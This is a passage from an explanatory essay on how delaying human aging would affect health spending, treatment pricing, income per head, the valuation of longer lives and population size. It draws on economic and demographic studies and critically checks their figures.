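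The American figures also show that total spending can rise while spending per year of life falls. Einav and Finkelstein estimate that the changes in health and survival raised expected health spending after 66 from $388,900 to $410,600, or by about 6 percent, while life expectancy at that age rose by 14 percent. Spending per remaining year of life therefore fell from about $22,400 to $20,800, and each added year cost only about $9,200. Expected spending on nursing homes and home care fell slightly, even though people lived longer, while spending on drugs and outpatient care rose.

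To isolate the effect of health, these estimates hold the cost of treating a person in a given state of health at its 2017 level. If they used the 1993 level instead, lifetime spending would have *fallen* by about $6,400. Actual spending grew far more than either calculation implies. After inflation, Medicare, the public health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over, spent about four times as much per person in 2019 as in 1990. New treatments, prices and changes in coverage must explain most of that growth. A society that delayed aging could therefore still have higher medical costs than today if it chose to buy more care.

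### The Goldman simulation

*Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging* (Goldman, Cutler and colleagues, 2013) gives the most detailed estimate of what delayed aging would do to public budgets. It uses the Future Elderly Model, which starts with a representative sample of Americans aged 51 or 52 and predicts each person's health, work and medical spending two years at a time. The paper compares current trends with three scenarios of medical progress, all phased in between 2010 and 2030. In the first scenario, the rate of new cancer cases falls by 25 percent, and in the second, the rate of new heart disease cases falls by the same amount. In the third, aging slows, so that the risks of death, disability and the main chronic diseases fall by 1.25 percent for each year of age past 50, or about 25 percent at age 70.

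In the projection, slower aging added 2.2 years to life expectancy at 51, about twice as much as progress against either disease alone. By 2060 there were 6.9 percent more Americans aged 65 and over than on current trends, and 15 percent more people in that age group without disabilities. Medicare spent less per person.

Total spending was higher, however, because there were more people to cover. In 2060, delayed aging added $295 billion to spending on Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. It also added about $125 billion to pensions and other income support, bringing the total increase to nearly $420 billion that year. As in the invented example, total spending rose while the cost per person fell. Slower aging does not change how many people reach 51, so total spending rises or falls with lifetime costs.

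According to the paper's abstract, the main source of extra spending is Social Security, the public pension program, but in the paper's own figures health care accounts for 70 percent of the increase. By contrast, Einav and Finkelstein find that pensions made up about 80 percent of the extra public spending per person from gains in longevity up to 2017. The estimates may differ partly because Goldman and colleagues include Medicaid and expect younger generations to reach old age in worse health, with more obesity and diabetes. The newer estimate has the advantage of describing changes that happened, though a treatment for aging did not cause them.

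Goldman and colleagues propose raising the eligibility age for Medicare gradually from 65 to 68 and the normal retirement age for Social Security from 67 to 68. In the simulation, these changes more than offset the extra public spending. They are modest because life expectancy rises by only 2.2 years, and a 20-year delay would require much larger ones.

If people retire later, they produce more and pay more tax. But if Medicare stops covering people aged 65 to 67, they still need medical care, and they, their employers or their insurers have to pay for it, so the government saves more than society as a whole does. In the 2016 interview, Goldman also warned that a higher eligibility age for Social Security places a heavier burden on people who are already sick or disabled, and wanted stronger support for them.

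### What the treatment could cost

The simulation leaves out the cost of treatment to slow aging. In the invented example, delayed aging saves $1,000 per person per year, so medical savings alone would cover a drug that people took every year of their lives if it cost less than $1,000 a year. If people started at 40, they would take it for 60 years out of 100, and it could cost up to about $1,670 a year. A treatment that people needed only once could cost up to $100,000. Ending aging altogether would save $4,600 per person per year, which could pay for a more expensive drug.

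If we count lifetime costs instead, no price is low enough to prevent an increase, because these costs rise by $60,000 even when the treatment is free. To keep medical costs per worker from rising, the treatment could cost up to about $2,240 per person per year. This limit is higher because more workers would share the cost.

Felizzi (2025), in *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value*, makes a similar calculation with real cost data. In a Dutch study, frail people aged 65 and over cost about €30,800 a year and others about €15,600. Felizzi models the effect of keeping people's pace of aging, as measured by an aging clock, from speeding up after 50. In the most optimistic scenario, fewer people become frail, and the health system saves 131,608 Swiss francs per person over 40 years, or about 3,300 francs a year. A treatment would have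 to cost less than that to pay for itself. The estimate is probably too high, because it stops at age 90 and leaves out much of the care that people would need at the end of longer lives. It also assumes that slowing the clock would prevent frailty, which no trial has established.

Goldman thinks a pill that delays aging would probably be "pretty expensive". In the 2013 simulation, about 113 million Americans are 65 or over in 2060 if aging slows. Giving each of them a drug that costs even $1,000 a year would add $113 billion to the annual bill, and many younger people would presumably take it as well.

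A treatment's price can be much higher than its cost to society, though. If a company charges $5,000 for a pill that costs $50 to make, most of the price is a transfer from patients and insurers to the company's owners, and part of it repays the cost of research. The price could fall a long way once patents expired and other companies could make the pill. A therapy that required months of skilled work for each patient would remain expensive.

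It would also be odd to demand that a treatment for aging pay for itself through medical savings, since few treatments do. *Economic effects of healthy ageing* notes that many ways of improving health may be cost-effective, meaning that the benefits are worth the money, without saving money overall. Goldman and colleagues value the added years of healthy life at $7.1 trillion over 50 years, counting each year at $100,000. In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) estimate that slowing aging enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion. These figures estimate what health and longer life are worth to people, so a government could not spend them on pensions or hospitals, but they are much larger than any plausible change in medical costs. In Felizzi's model, a person would be willing to pay up to 6.7 million francs for the longer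 and healthier life, about 50 times what the health system would save.

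## What healthier long lives would do to income

Kuruc and Manley expect delaying aging to save a few percent of GDP a year in medical costs, and expect a much larger gain from longer working lives. Income per head equals average output per worker multiplied by the share of people who work. If workers stay as productive as before, income per head therefore changes in proportion to that share.

### Fifty percent more workers, 25 percent more people

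Kuruc and Manley start from a standard equation for income per head:

y = A·F(K, L)/N

Here A is productivity, K is capital (such as machines and buildings), L is the number of workers and N is the number of people. F describes how capital and labor combine to produce output. It has constant returns to scale, which means doubling both K and L doubles output. For example, a company could double its production by building a second, identical factory and hiring an identical workforce to run it.

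If a treatment delays aging by 20 years and people live to 100 instead of 80, the population eventually grows by 25 percent. Kuruc and Manley assume a standard working life of about 40 years, so another 20 years of work means 50 percent more workers. They also assume that capital grows as fast as the workforce, so output rises by 50 percent, and 25 percent more people share it.

They report a 25 percent rise in income per head, which they get by subtracting 25 percent from 50 percent. Subtraction is a good approximation only when both percentages are small, and the correct figure is 20 percent, because 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. The error doesn't affect their main claim that income per head would rise by 50 percent or more, because that total includes another 25 percent from the higher productivity of a larger population, and the two gains multiply to give 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

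The 20 percent gain permanently raises the level of income, not its growth rate. If income per head normally grows by 2 percent a year, the gain equals about nine years of growth. For comparison, Kuruc and Manley cite standard projections in which climate change costs less than 10 percent of annual income per head, and pessimistic ones in which it costs about 30 percent.

In the baseline, people work for 45 years rather than 40, so a 20-year delay adds only 44 percent to the workforce and 16 percent to income per head. The same calculation for all four cases, with baseline income set at 100, gives:

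| Case | Worker share | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56% | 100 |
| Added frail years | 45% | 80 |
| Delayed aging | 65% | 116 |
| No aging | 98% | 174 |

Living to 100 could make people 16 percent richer or 20 percent poorer on average, depending on whether they work in the added years. Even if aging ended completely, extra workers alone could never raise income per person by more than 78 percent, because the share of people who work starts at 56 percent and can't exceed 100 percent. Any further gain would have to come from higher output per worker.

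Kuruc and Manley call their estimate conservative because it assumes the added workers have average productivity. Workers become more productive as they gain experience, until declining health outweighs the gains, so healthy people in their sixties and seventies might be among the most productive. They also expect the treatment to more than double the time leading researchers spend at their peak, since scientists train for so long that decline begins soon after their training ends.

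But the added workers could also be less productive than average if their skills were out of date, and some people would retire anyway. The 56 percent threshold applies to output as well as years of work, so income per head rises only if people produce, in an average added year, more than 56 percent of what a worker produces in an ordinary year. Suppose three-quarters of people aged 65 to 85 worked, and each produced three-quarters as much as a younger worker. Income per head would then stay the same.

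The assumption about capital matters too. If capital earned a third of national income, roughly as it does now, and didn't grow at all, 50 percent more workers would produce only 31 percent more output, and income per head would rise by 5 percent. This case is extreme, because the extra workers would arrive over 20 years and companies would have time to build workplaces for them. Still, someone who works for 65 years needs to save less each year for a 15-year retirement than someone who works for 45. Gruss and colleagues expect longer working lives to reduce saving for this reason, so capital might grow by somewhat less than 50 percent.

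The calculation also leaves out the price of the treatment and changes in how much free time people take. A drug that cost $1,000 per person per year would use up a little over 1 percent of American income. People with 65 working years ahead of them might take longer holidays or go back to university at 50, which would lower measured income without necessarily making anyone worse off.

### Slowing aging by one year

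Kuruc and Manley compare two societies, each in a steady state. Silver Linings, a tool and report released in 2026, simulates the American economy during the transition between such states. Raiany Romanni-Klein built it with the economists Jason DeBacker and Richard Evans, and interviewed 102 scientists about which advances were plausible, according to the American Federation for Aging Research's announcement, *Scholar-in-Residence Raiany Romanni-Klein, PhD, launches interactive Silverlinings.bio tool*.

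The tool uses an overlapping-generations model, in which people of every adult age are alive at the same time. In each simulated year, people of each age decide how much to work, spend and save, given their wages, the interest rate and their chance of surviving. Companies hire the workers and invest the savings. The model calculates the wages and interest rates at which all these decisions are consistent, then ages everyone by a year.

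The model represents aging with three schedules, which show how productive people are at each age, how likely they are to die and how likely they are to have a child. To slow aging by one year, the modelers shift the schedules for everyone over 40, so that 41-year-olds have the productivity, death rate and birth rate of 40-year-olds, and 66-year-olds have those of 65-year-olds. Older workers immediately produce more, while deaths fall and the population grows over time. People also save differently because they expect to live and earn for longer.

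According to the newsletter Fitt Insider (2026), slowing aging by one year in the released version of the model adds about $408 billion a year to American GDP and $27 trillion over the long run. It also saves 1.72 million lives by 2050. The yearly gain is about 1.3 percent of GDP. Even if all the people saved were alive at the same time, they would add only about 0.5 percent to the population, so most of the gain would be higher income per person. These numbers depend on choices that the modelers revised after a draft that put the long-run gain at $22.5 trillion.

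The draft also broke the gain into parts. Slowing the aging of the brain alone by one year added $364 billion a year, because the modelers assumed that the brain accounts for about 70 percent of labor productivity but only 20 percent of deaths. Slowing reproductive aging by a year added just $11 billion a year at first. The extra births alone lowered GDP by about $3 billion a year in the near term, since babies don't work and their parents work less for a while. Most of the early gain from slower aging therefore comes from making people in their fifties and sixties more productive, and little comes from keeping more of them alive.

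More organ transplants would have nearly the opposite effect. The draft simulated a fourfold increase in life-saving transplants, which lowered death rates after age 40 to those of people about five months younger but left productivity unchanged. Total GDP could still rise, because some of the survivors would work, but GDP per head fell by $317 a year. That is well under half a percent, and elsewhere the draft describes all its simulations as raising GDP per head. Still, a fall is what we would expect from the share of people who work, since many of those saved are retired or too ill to work much, so output grows more slowly than the population. *Peakspan* (2025), a paper on extending the most productive years of life, also distinguishes medical progress that restores people's abilities from progress that only keeps them alive. It predicts economic stagnation or decline if the second kind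 dominates.

If each further year of slower aging added as much to GDP as the first, a 20-year delay would raise GDP by about 27 percent based on Silver Linings, compared with 50 percent in Kuruc and Manley's calculation. Much of the difference is probably because the Silver Linings draft assumed that only half the population would benefit from a treatment and that the retirement age would stay the same.

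### What older populations have done to income so far

Nobody has slowed aging in a human population, so economists can't directly observe the effect on income. They can instead study what happens when a larger share of the population is old. Simply comparing places with older and younger populations would be misleading, because a weak economy can itself make a population older. If a region's factories close, for example, young people move away and older people stay.

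Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023), in *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth, the Labor Force, and Productivity*, avoid this problem by using each American state's past age structure, since someone who was 50 in 1980 would be 60 in 1990 whatever happened to the local economy. They used residents' ages ten years earlier and national survival rates to predict how much older each state's population would become, then used only this predicted change to estimate the effect of aging on growth between 1980 and 2010.

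Maestas and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in the share of adults who are 60 or over, for example from 24 to 26.4 percent, lowered GDP per head by 5.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 9 percent. Only a third of the loss came from lower employment. The share of people working did not clearly change within any age group, so employment fell mainly because more people were at ages when fewer people work.

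The other two-thirds came from lower output per hour, which earlier forecasts had largely ignored. Wages fell by 3.4 percent for workers aged 60 and over, and by 2.9 percent for those aged 40 to 59. One possible explanation is that experienced people make their colleagues more productive until they retire. Another is that older populations start fewer businesses and adopt fewer new technologies.

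Delayed aging raises the share of adults who are 60 or over from a third in the baseline to half. If the relationship that Maestas and colleagues found still held, income per head would fall by about 20 percent, whereas Kuruc and Manley calculate a rise of 20 percent. But the people over 60 in the American data were aging at the usual rate. In that population, having more people over 60 also meant having more retirees and more people in poor health, so we can't tell from the estimate which of these lowered income.

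By contrast, *Population Aging, Retirement, and Aggregate Productivity* (2023) finds that productivity falls by 5 to 6 percent when the number of pensioners per 100 workers rises by ten. Delayed aging would lower that number from 33 to 23. If the effect also works in reverse, productivity would rise by a few percent, on top of the gain from having more workers. If longer lives instead meant more frail years, the number would jump to 78. That is far outside the range the study could have measured, but productivity would fairly clearly fall.

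Retirement is probably the better guide, because delayed aging would add many older workers and no additional retirees. Some of the loss that Maestas and colleagues measured might still remain. Healthy 75-year-olds may be less willing than 30-year-olds to start a company because they have more to lose or are used to doing things a certain way. Results from individual states also may not fully apply to a whole country, where the federal government can respond by changing taxes or pension rules. Maestas and colleagues discuss research on 169 countries showing that income per head grew faster where the workforce aged more, perhaps because companies short of workers invested in automation. Other economists have found that the relationship turns negative where this extra investment doesn't happen.

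Gruss and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund studied health itself, using survey data to link better cognitive ability to longer careers. In 2022, the average 70-year-old did as well on tests of memory, verbal fluency and basic mathematics as a 53-year-old had in 2000. A decade's worth of this improvement was associated with about 30 percent higher earnings among people with jobs.

Gruss and colleagues tried to separate the effect of health on work from the effect of work on health by examining changes in health that came with chronic diseases, which they treated as partly random after allowing for habits such as smoking. This gave larger estimates than the simple correlations did. But if arthritis forced a builder to stop working without affecting his memory, the method would count his lost earnings as an effect of cognitive decline, so the 30 percent figure is probably too high.

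The employment of 70-year-olds is another reason for caution. They work far less than 53-year-olds did in 2000, even if they now think as well as those 53-year-olds did. Gruss and colleagues find that better health has a weaker effect on whether people work in their sixties and seventies than in their fifties. They mention outdated skills, pension rules and age discrimination as possible reasons, none of which a treatment for aging would remove.

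Gruss and colleagues then put the effects of better health into an overlapping-generations model that covers about two-thirds of the world economy. In the model, healthier older workers add about 0.4 percentage points a year to world growth between 2025 and 2050, which would make world output about 10 percent larger by 2050. Growth still slows by 1.1 points compared with 2016 to 2018, but it would slow by 1.5 points without the health gains. The contribution of better health then fades to about 0.1 points a year, partly because the researchers assume that health improves more and more slowly. People in the model also retire one month later every year, except in India and a bloc of 44 low-income countries. These estimates are for ordinary gains in health, and a treatment that delayed aging by 20 years would be a much bigger change. Still, the study makes it more plausible that healthier people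 would produce more, and suggests that much of the gain depends on whether they keep working.

### What people would pay for longer lives

GDP per head is a strange measure of whether longer lives are good. It rises whenever a retired person dies, because the same output is divided among fewer people. A healthy 90-year-old who gardens and sees her grandchildren adds almost nothing to GDP, but another year of life is worth a great deal to her.

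Economists estimate the money value of such years from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, for instance by accepting lower wages for safer jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $11.5 million to prevent one death on average. This total is called the value of a statistical life. Scott and colleagues use an average of $11.5 million for Americans aged 25 to 65.

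In their model, the value of a life is the sum of the values of the years a person might still live, each multiplied by the chance of surviving to it and discounted because it is in the future. Each year's value depends on the person's health, spending and free time. A treatment that improves health or survival raises the total, and the increase is what the person should be willing to pay for the treatment.

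Scott and colleagues compare three kinds of improvement, which they name after fictional characters. The Struldbruggs of *Gulliver's Travels* live on while their health keeps declining, much as in the case of added frail years. Dorian Gray stays healthy but lives no longer. Peter Pan doesn't age, and his name stands for slower aging, which improves both health and survival. A fourth case, named after the comic-book hero Wolverine, is a single treatment at 65 that makes people biologically younger. The working-paper version, by Ellison, Scott and Sinclair (2021), in *All's Well That Ages Well*, gives these values for the first added year:

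| Improvement | Value at birth | Value at 40 | Value at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life, health declines as now | $97,000–118,000 | $199,000–232,000 | $258,000–286,000 |
| Better health, same length of life | $216,000–242,000 | $430,000–473,000 | $537,000–571,000 |
| Slower aging | $179,000 | $334,000 | $379,000 |
| Rejuvenation at 65 | $104,000 | $229,000 | $340,000 |

The added year is a year of *healthy* life expectancy in the row for better health and a year of life expectancy in the other rows. The ranges depend on whether the gains come mainly before or after the ages at which people now decline. The values rise with age because older people would benefit sooner and are more likely to live long enough to benefit.

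The first added year of health is worth about twice as much as the first added year of survival alone. But if people don't also live longer, further years of health quickly lose value. For a 40-year-old, the tenth added year of health is worth 23 to 51 percent less than the first, while the tenth year gained by slowing aging is worth only 14 percent less. The drop is smaller because slowing aging adds both health and years, and each makes the other more valuable.

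Treating several diseases at once has a similar advantage over curing them one by one. Scott and colleagues simulated the diabetes drug metformin, using its apparent effects on five groups of diseases in 41,204 diabetic men with an average age of 75. The drug's total value significantly exceeded the sum of its values for each disease separately. Effects this large are doubtful until a trial confirms them, but the argument for treating diseases together doesn't depend on metformin.

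Slowing aging enough to raise life expectancy by one year is worth $37.6 trillion across the American population, of which $29.7 trillion goes to people who were alive in 2017 and $7.9 trillion to people not yet born. The $29.7 trillion comes to about $91,000 per person, less than most of the values in the table, probably because a slowdown that adds a full year for a newborn adds less for someone who has already done much of their aging. Ten more years are worth $367 trillion, almost ten times as much as one. Each further year is worth less to any individual, but slower aging makes the population larger and older, and older people value further gains more highly. In *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing*, Ashwin, Ellison and Scott (2025) argue that American health has deteriorated in this century despite rising health spending, and that large improvements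 now require treating the causes of age-related diseases.

These trillions and the other values placed on longer life are not forecasts of economic growth. Scott explains in the *economic case for curbing aging*, an article published by the venture capital firm a16z, that the estimate for one added year of life is equivalent to about $700 billion annually, or more than 3 percent of GDP. Adding that amount to the $408 billion of output from Silver Linings would count some of the benefit twice, because people in Scott and colleagues' model also work and earn in their added years.

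Kuruc and Manley can combine income and longevity more safely because they value higher income in every year of life separately from the additional years. They value a healthy year at $100,000 to $150,000, as American agencies do, so 20 more years are worth $2 million to $3 million per person. Spread over a 100-year life, this is like raising annual spending by $20,000 to $30,000. When they add the 50 percent rise in income, they judge the treatment to be about as good as doubling everyone's income. It would be better still using Scott and colleagues' values. If we fill in the years their table skips, 20 years of slower aging are worth about $2.9 million to a newborn and $5.7 million to a 40-year-old.

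A later paper by Scott's group, *International Gains to Achieving Healthy Longevity* (2023), applies the method to a range of countries. One more year of life expectancy from slower aging is worth about 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually. Stating the benefit as a share of GDP makes countries easier to compare, because people in poor countries can pay less for a year of life even if it matters just as much to them.

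All these values come from extrapolating what people accept for tiny changes in risk to decades of life. The method is also sensitive to its assumptions. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much better off Americans have become since 1940. In its main calculation, well-being over a lifetime has risen more than fivefold, but if the right interest rate is four percentage points higher, it has fallen by more than half. The ranking of the treatments is more reliable than the dollar amounts, as Scott and colleagues say of their own results.

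Even so, longer lives can lower average income and still be worth far more to the people who live them than the income lost. The gap is sometimes too large for reasonable changes in the assumptions to close. In the Silver Linings draft, more transplants lower GDP per head by $317 a year, or about $12,500 over the remaining life of a 40-year-old. They also add roughly 0.44 years of life, worth about $88,000 at the lowest value in the table for a 40-year-old.

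## How many people there would be

If people live longer and have as many children as before, more of them are alive at once. The size of a stationary population equals the number of births per year multiplied by the average lifespan. A million births a year, which keep the baseline population at 80 million, would sustain 100 million people if they lived to 100 on average, or a billion if they didn't age and lived 1,000 years on average.

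The 25 percent rise from delayed aging would take only 20 years if the treatment reached everyone in the baseline population at once. The Stanford biologist Shripad Tuljapurkar warned in *Increased life span may up economic woes* (2006) that the world's population would grow "right away" if such therapies spread. Kuruc and Manley expect a slower rise. In 2050 there will be fewer people in their seventies and eighties than in middle age, so a treatment everyone took from that year would not have its full effect until just after 2100.

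Without aging, the population would grow for much longer. If births stayed at a million a year, the original population of 80 million would reach about 168 million after a century and 500 million after about 600 years. That assumes women keep having about two children each. Over such long periods, the number of children affects population size more than the length of life does.

### Why fertility decides the long run

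Suppose that each generation is q times the size of the last. If women have 1.5 children on average, q is about 0.75, because two parents need roughly two children to replace them. (The replacement level is nearer 2.1, mainly because slightly more boys than girls are born and some children die.) In the limiting case, nobody ever dies. A first generation of G people then grows to a total of

G(1 + q + q² + q³ + …)

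If q is less than 1, each generation adds fewer people than the last, and the total approaches G/(1 − q). With q = 0.75, the population levels off at four times the first generation, even though everyone lives forever. If women have exactly two children, every generation adds another G people, and the population grows without limit but at a steady pace. If they have more than two, each generation adds more people than the last.

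Four times the first generation is much less than four times the population, because many people alive at the start have already had their children. Suppose that deaths stopped in the baseline population of 80 million and women then had an average of 1.5 children each, at age 30. Only the 30 million people under 30 would still have children. They would have 22.5 million children, about 17 million grandchildren and so on, for a total of 90 million descendants. The population would approach 170 million, a little over twice its original size.

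IEET's *Longevity = Overpopulation* compares the end of death with a modest rise in births. Its example starts with a generation of 1,000 people and assumes that women have two children each, at age 20. If nobody dies, there are 26,000 people after 500 years. If people still die at 80 but women have 2.5 children on average, there are at least 780,000. Having children later would slow the growth caused by higher birth rates. With 2.5 children per woman, the population doubles about every 62 years if women give birth at 20, and about every 186 years if they wait until 60, which might be possible if their bodies didn't age.

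Olshansky made a similar point in testimony to the US President's Council on Bioethics in 2002, quoted in More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*. He said that if Americans became immortal, the population would grow more slowly than it did during the baby boom after the Second World War. With 15 births per 1,000 people a year and no deaths, it would grow by 1.5 percent a year and double in about 47 years (Olshansky said 53). The growth rate would then fall if fertility stayed below two children per woman, because a growing share of the population would have finished having children.

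The same pattern appears in projections for the whole world. Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013), in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, let life expectancy rise by two years per decade up to a set maximum, and combined this with different levels of fertility. These are some of their results for 2200, in billions of people:

| Children per woman | Life expectancy up to 90 | Life expectancy up to 100 |
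|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.75 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 2.0 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 2.5 | 33.5 | 35.6 |

One more child per woman makes the population more than 13 times as large, while ten more years of life add between 6 and 14 percent to it. The extra years add the largest percentage where fertility is lowest, because the oldest people in a shrinking population belong to larger generations than the youngest.

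### Sweden without aging

The demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova published the best-known projections of what defeating aging would do to a real population in 2010. They chose Sweden for its detailed and accurate records. In 2005 it had about 9 million people, and without any treatment their model had the population falling by a third by 2105. More, an advocate of life extension, reports these results:

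| Scenario | Change from 2005 to 2105 |
|---|---|
| Everyone stops aging at 60 | +22% |
| Only 10 percent of people stop aging | −28% |
| 10 percent at first, 1 percent more each year, and a last 5 percent who always refuse | −13.5% |
| After 60, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a ten-year-old | +22% |
| The same, starting at 40 | +47% |

If a treatment stopped everyone's aging at 60, median lifespan would rise from 84 to 134 years for men and from 88 to 180 for women. Sweden's population would grow by 22 percent between 2005 and 2105, to 11 million. Without the treatment it would fall to 6 million, so the treatment would make the 2105 population more than 80 percent larger than it would otherwise be. The rise from 2005 looks small because low birth rates offset much of the treatment's effect.

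A hundred years is also short compared with a median lifespan of 134 or 180. Most of the people the treatment saved from dying of old age would still be alive in 2105, and the population could keep growing for a while. Gavrilov and Gavrilova explain in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018) that the population would still have an upper limit if women had fewer than two children on average. They declined to give a figure for the world, which would need a separate study and depend on assumptions about fertility.

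### Would the population triple and stay there?

The philosopher John Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour came to more worrying conclusions, using a formula that projects population from life expectancy and the number and spacing of children. *Life Extension and Overpopulation* (Davis, 2023) presents a revised version, developed with Davoudpour, that also includes deaths from causes other than aging. It shows no significant population growth if people live to 120 and have as few children as people in rich countries do now. But Davis and Davoudpour conclude that if aging stopped and people lived for 1,000 years on average, severe overpopulation could follow even at very low fertility.

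Davis had earlier given an example in *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, an essay for general readers in ORBITER. Davis writes that if a billion people live for 150 years on average and have 1.5 children per woman, their number will triple in 125 years and then stay at 3 billion indefinitely.

The first half of this is right if the billion people all belong to one generation. With 30 years between generations, five generations are alive after 120 years, totaling 3.05 billion people. But when the first generation dies at 150, the population loses a billion people and gains only about 240 million through births. The total falls to 2.3 billion, then keeps falling by a quarter every 30 years, and by year 240 it is below a billion again. A population with finite lives and fertility below replacement must eventually shrink, because each generation that dies is larger than the one being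 born.

Davis says that with half a child per woman, the population would rise by a third for a few generations and then steadily decline. The formula G/(1 − q) gives the same rise when q = 0.25. The population must also decline at 1.5 children per woman, but more slowly.

Starting with a single generation also exaggerates the peak. If the baseline population, which includes people of all ages, began living to 150 and having 1.5 children per woman, it would peak after 70 years at about 55 percent above its original size. It would return to its original size after roughly 135 years.

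The warning about 1,000-year lives is more plausible, though it also depends on fertility. In the no-aging case, with 1.5 children per woman, the baseline population would grow by two-thirds over about 200 years, then take another 600 to shrink back to its original size. The same growth would take the world from 8.2 billion people to nearly 14 billion, or somewhat more, because the world's population is younger than the baseline's. With one child per woman, the population would grow by only about a fifth, which would hardly count as severe overpopulation. With two, it would keep growing toward 12.5 times its original size, which for the world would mean more than 100 billion people.

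### Limits on children

Critics of life extension have long argued that it would lead to overpopulation. This is often called the Malthusian objection, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. The philosopher Peter Singer, quoted by Davis, feared that there would "soon be more people than the world can support", and two-thirds of Americans in a Pew survey about life extension shared this worry.

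To prevent overpopulation, Davis proposes a policy he calls Forced Choice. People could extend their lives or have as many children as they wished, but not both. He defends it with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows a government to restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others. Overpopulation would harm people who couldn't afford the treatment or didn't want it. Davis also argues that anyone who chose the treatment would have consented to the limit on children, since they could have chosen a normal lifespan without that limit.

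Someone who wanted both could reply that the policy harms them too. Davis answers that failing to get what you want is not the relevant kind of harm. If it were, a law against drunk driving would wrong people who like to drink at the wheel. He also suggests that people may have a right only to the medical help they need to live a *normal* lifespan. This argument is weaker, because medicine has already raised the normal lifespan a great deal, and few people think a government could withhold vaccines or heart surgery from parents of large families. If the right to treatment grows as medicine improves, it might come to include treatment for aging.

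Davis argues from consequences as well as rights. If the policy does harm the people it restricts, he would compare that harm with the harm of a growing population crisis. The comparison favors limits only where a crisis is likely, that is, where people live radically longer and fertility is near or above two children per woman.

Another objection is that radical life extension would probably be wrong because governments would probably fail to enforce any limit on having children. Davis and Davoudpour reject this argument, and there are reasons to doubt it in any case. Enforcement would be easier if people needed regular treatment, because clinics could check whether a patient had kept to the limit, though stopping treatment for someone who had an extra child would be a brutal penalty. Enforcement would be much harder if one injection lasted for life or people could get treatment abroad.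 But even a complete failure to enforce the limit would not lead to overpopulation if people chose to have few children anyway, as most people in rich countries already do.

Some philosophers think that overpopulation could never justify withholding the treatment. Cutas (2008), in *Life extension, overpopulation and the right to life*, argues that people of any age have a right not to be denied meaningful life against their will. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, the philosopher John Harris would rather limit reproduction than the length of life if there were too many people. More likens withholding the treatment because of overpopulation to refusing to treat a child with pneumonia because she would take up space once she recovered. By contrast, *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* suggests that someone might reasonably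 give up the treatment out of love for others, to avoid the risk of governments limiting births.

The essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* goes further and suggests that longer lives will probably make the population smaller. When fewer children died of malaria, birth rates fell by even more, and the countries where people live longest now have shrinking populations. That history is encouraging, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the reason parents have fewer children when more of them survive doesn't apply when more 80-year-olds survive.

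### A shrinking world

Many demographers and economists now worry more about too few people than about too many. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. It projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The worldwide average fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to the research institute IISD, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1. AP's *World population is projected to grow* (2024) reported that China's population would drop from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100.

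The peak may come earlier. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper that the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author published in August 2026. They estimate that births per woman worldwide have fallen to about 2.2 or lower, which may already be below the replacement level. That level is higher for the world than for rich countries because more people die young. In their model, world population peaks at 9 billion in 2056.

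Longer lives would slow the population's decline but not stop it. If women have 1.5 children at age 30, delaying aging by 20 years would eventually make the population about 40 percent larger at any given time, compared with 25 percent in a stationary population. It would still shrink by about 1 percent a year, so it would reach each smaller size about 35 years later. Kuruc and Manley estimate that if everyone took such a treatment from 2050, the world population would peak around 2100 instead of 2086.

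Over a few decades, though, fewer deaths can do more than extra births to limit population decline. Gietel-Basten, Pothisiri and Scherbov (2025), in *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*, projected national populations to 2050 with no migration. They compared two extreme scenarios, one in which death rates dropped at once to Japan's and one in which fertility rose at once to the replacement level. In at least 28 countries and territories, lower death rates preserved more of the population than higher fertility did. The effect was largest in eastern Europe, where many people, especially men, die early. Across 13 European countries with steep projected declines, the population would fall from 267.3 million to 233.5 million by 2050 with neither change, to 253.2 million with replacement fertility, and to 265.6 million with Japanese death rates.

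Where people already live long, raising fertility to replacement would add more people than lowering death rates. Italy would have 50.4 million people in 2050 with neither change, 51.0 million with Japan's death rates and 55.9 million with replacement fertility. A treatment for aging could increase Italy's population more than Japan's death rates would, because it would push death rates much lower. The 2050 figures leave out most of the compounding effect of higher fertility, because most children born after 2022 would not have children of their own until later. In the long run, replacement fertility would end the population decline, while low death rates alone would not. Still, governments know a good deal about how to prevent early deaths, and Gietel-Basten and colleagues point out that policies to raise birth rates have mostly failed.

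### More people, more ideas

Whether extra people make the world better in themselves is a moral question, but they also affect everyone else's income. Economists give two main reasons why a larger population might be richer per head. One is that some costs are fixed. A road between a village and a city costs about the same to build however many people use it, so each person pays less when more people share it. The other is that people can share ideas without using them up. Once someone had discovered that a mixture of salt, sugar and water saves people from dying of dehydration, every parent in the world could use the recipe. A larger population makes more discoveries and has more people to benefit from each one.

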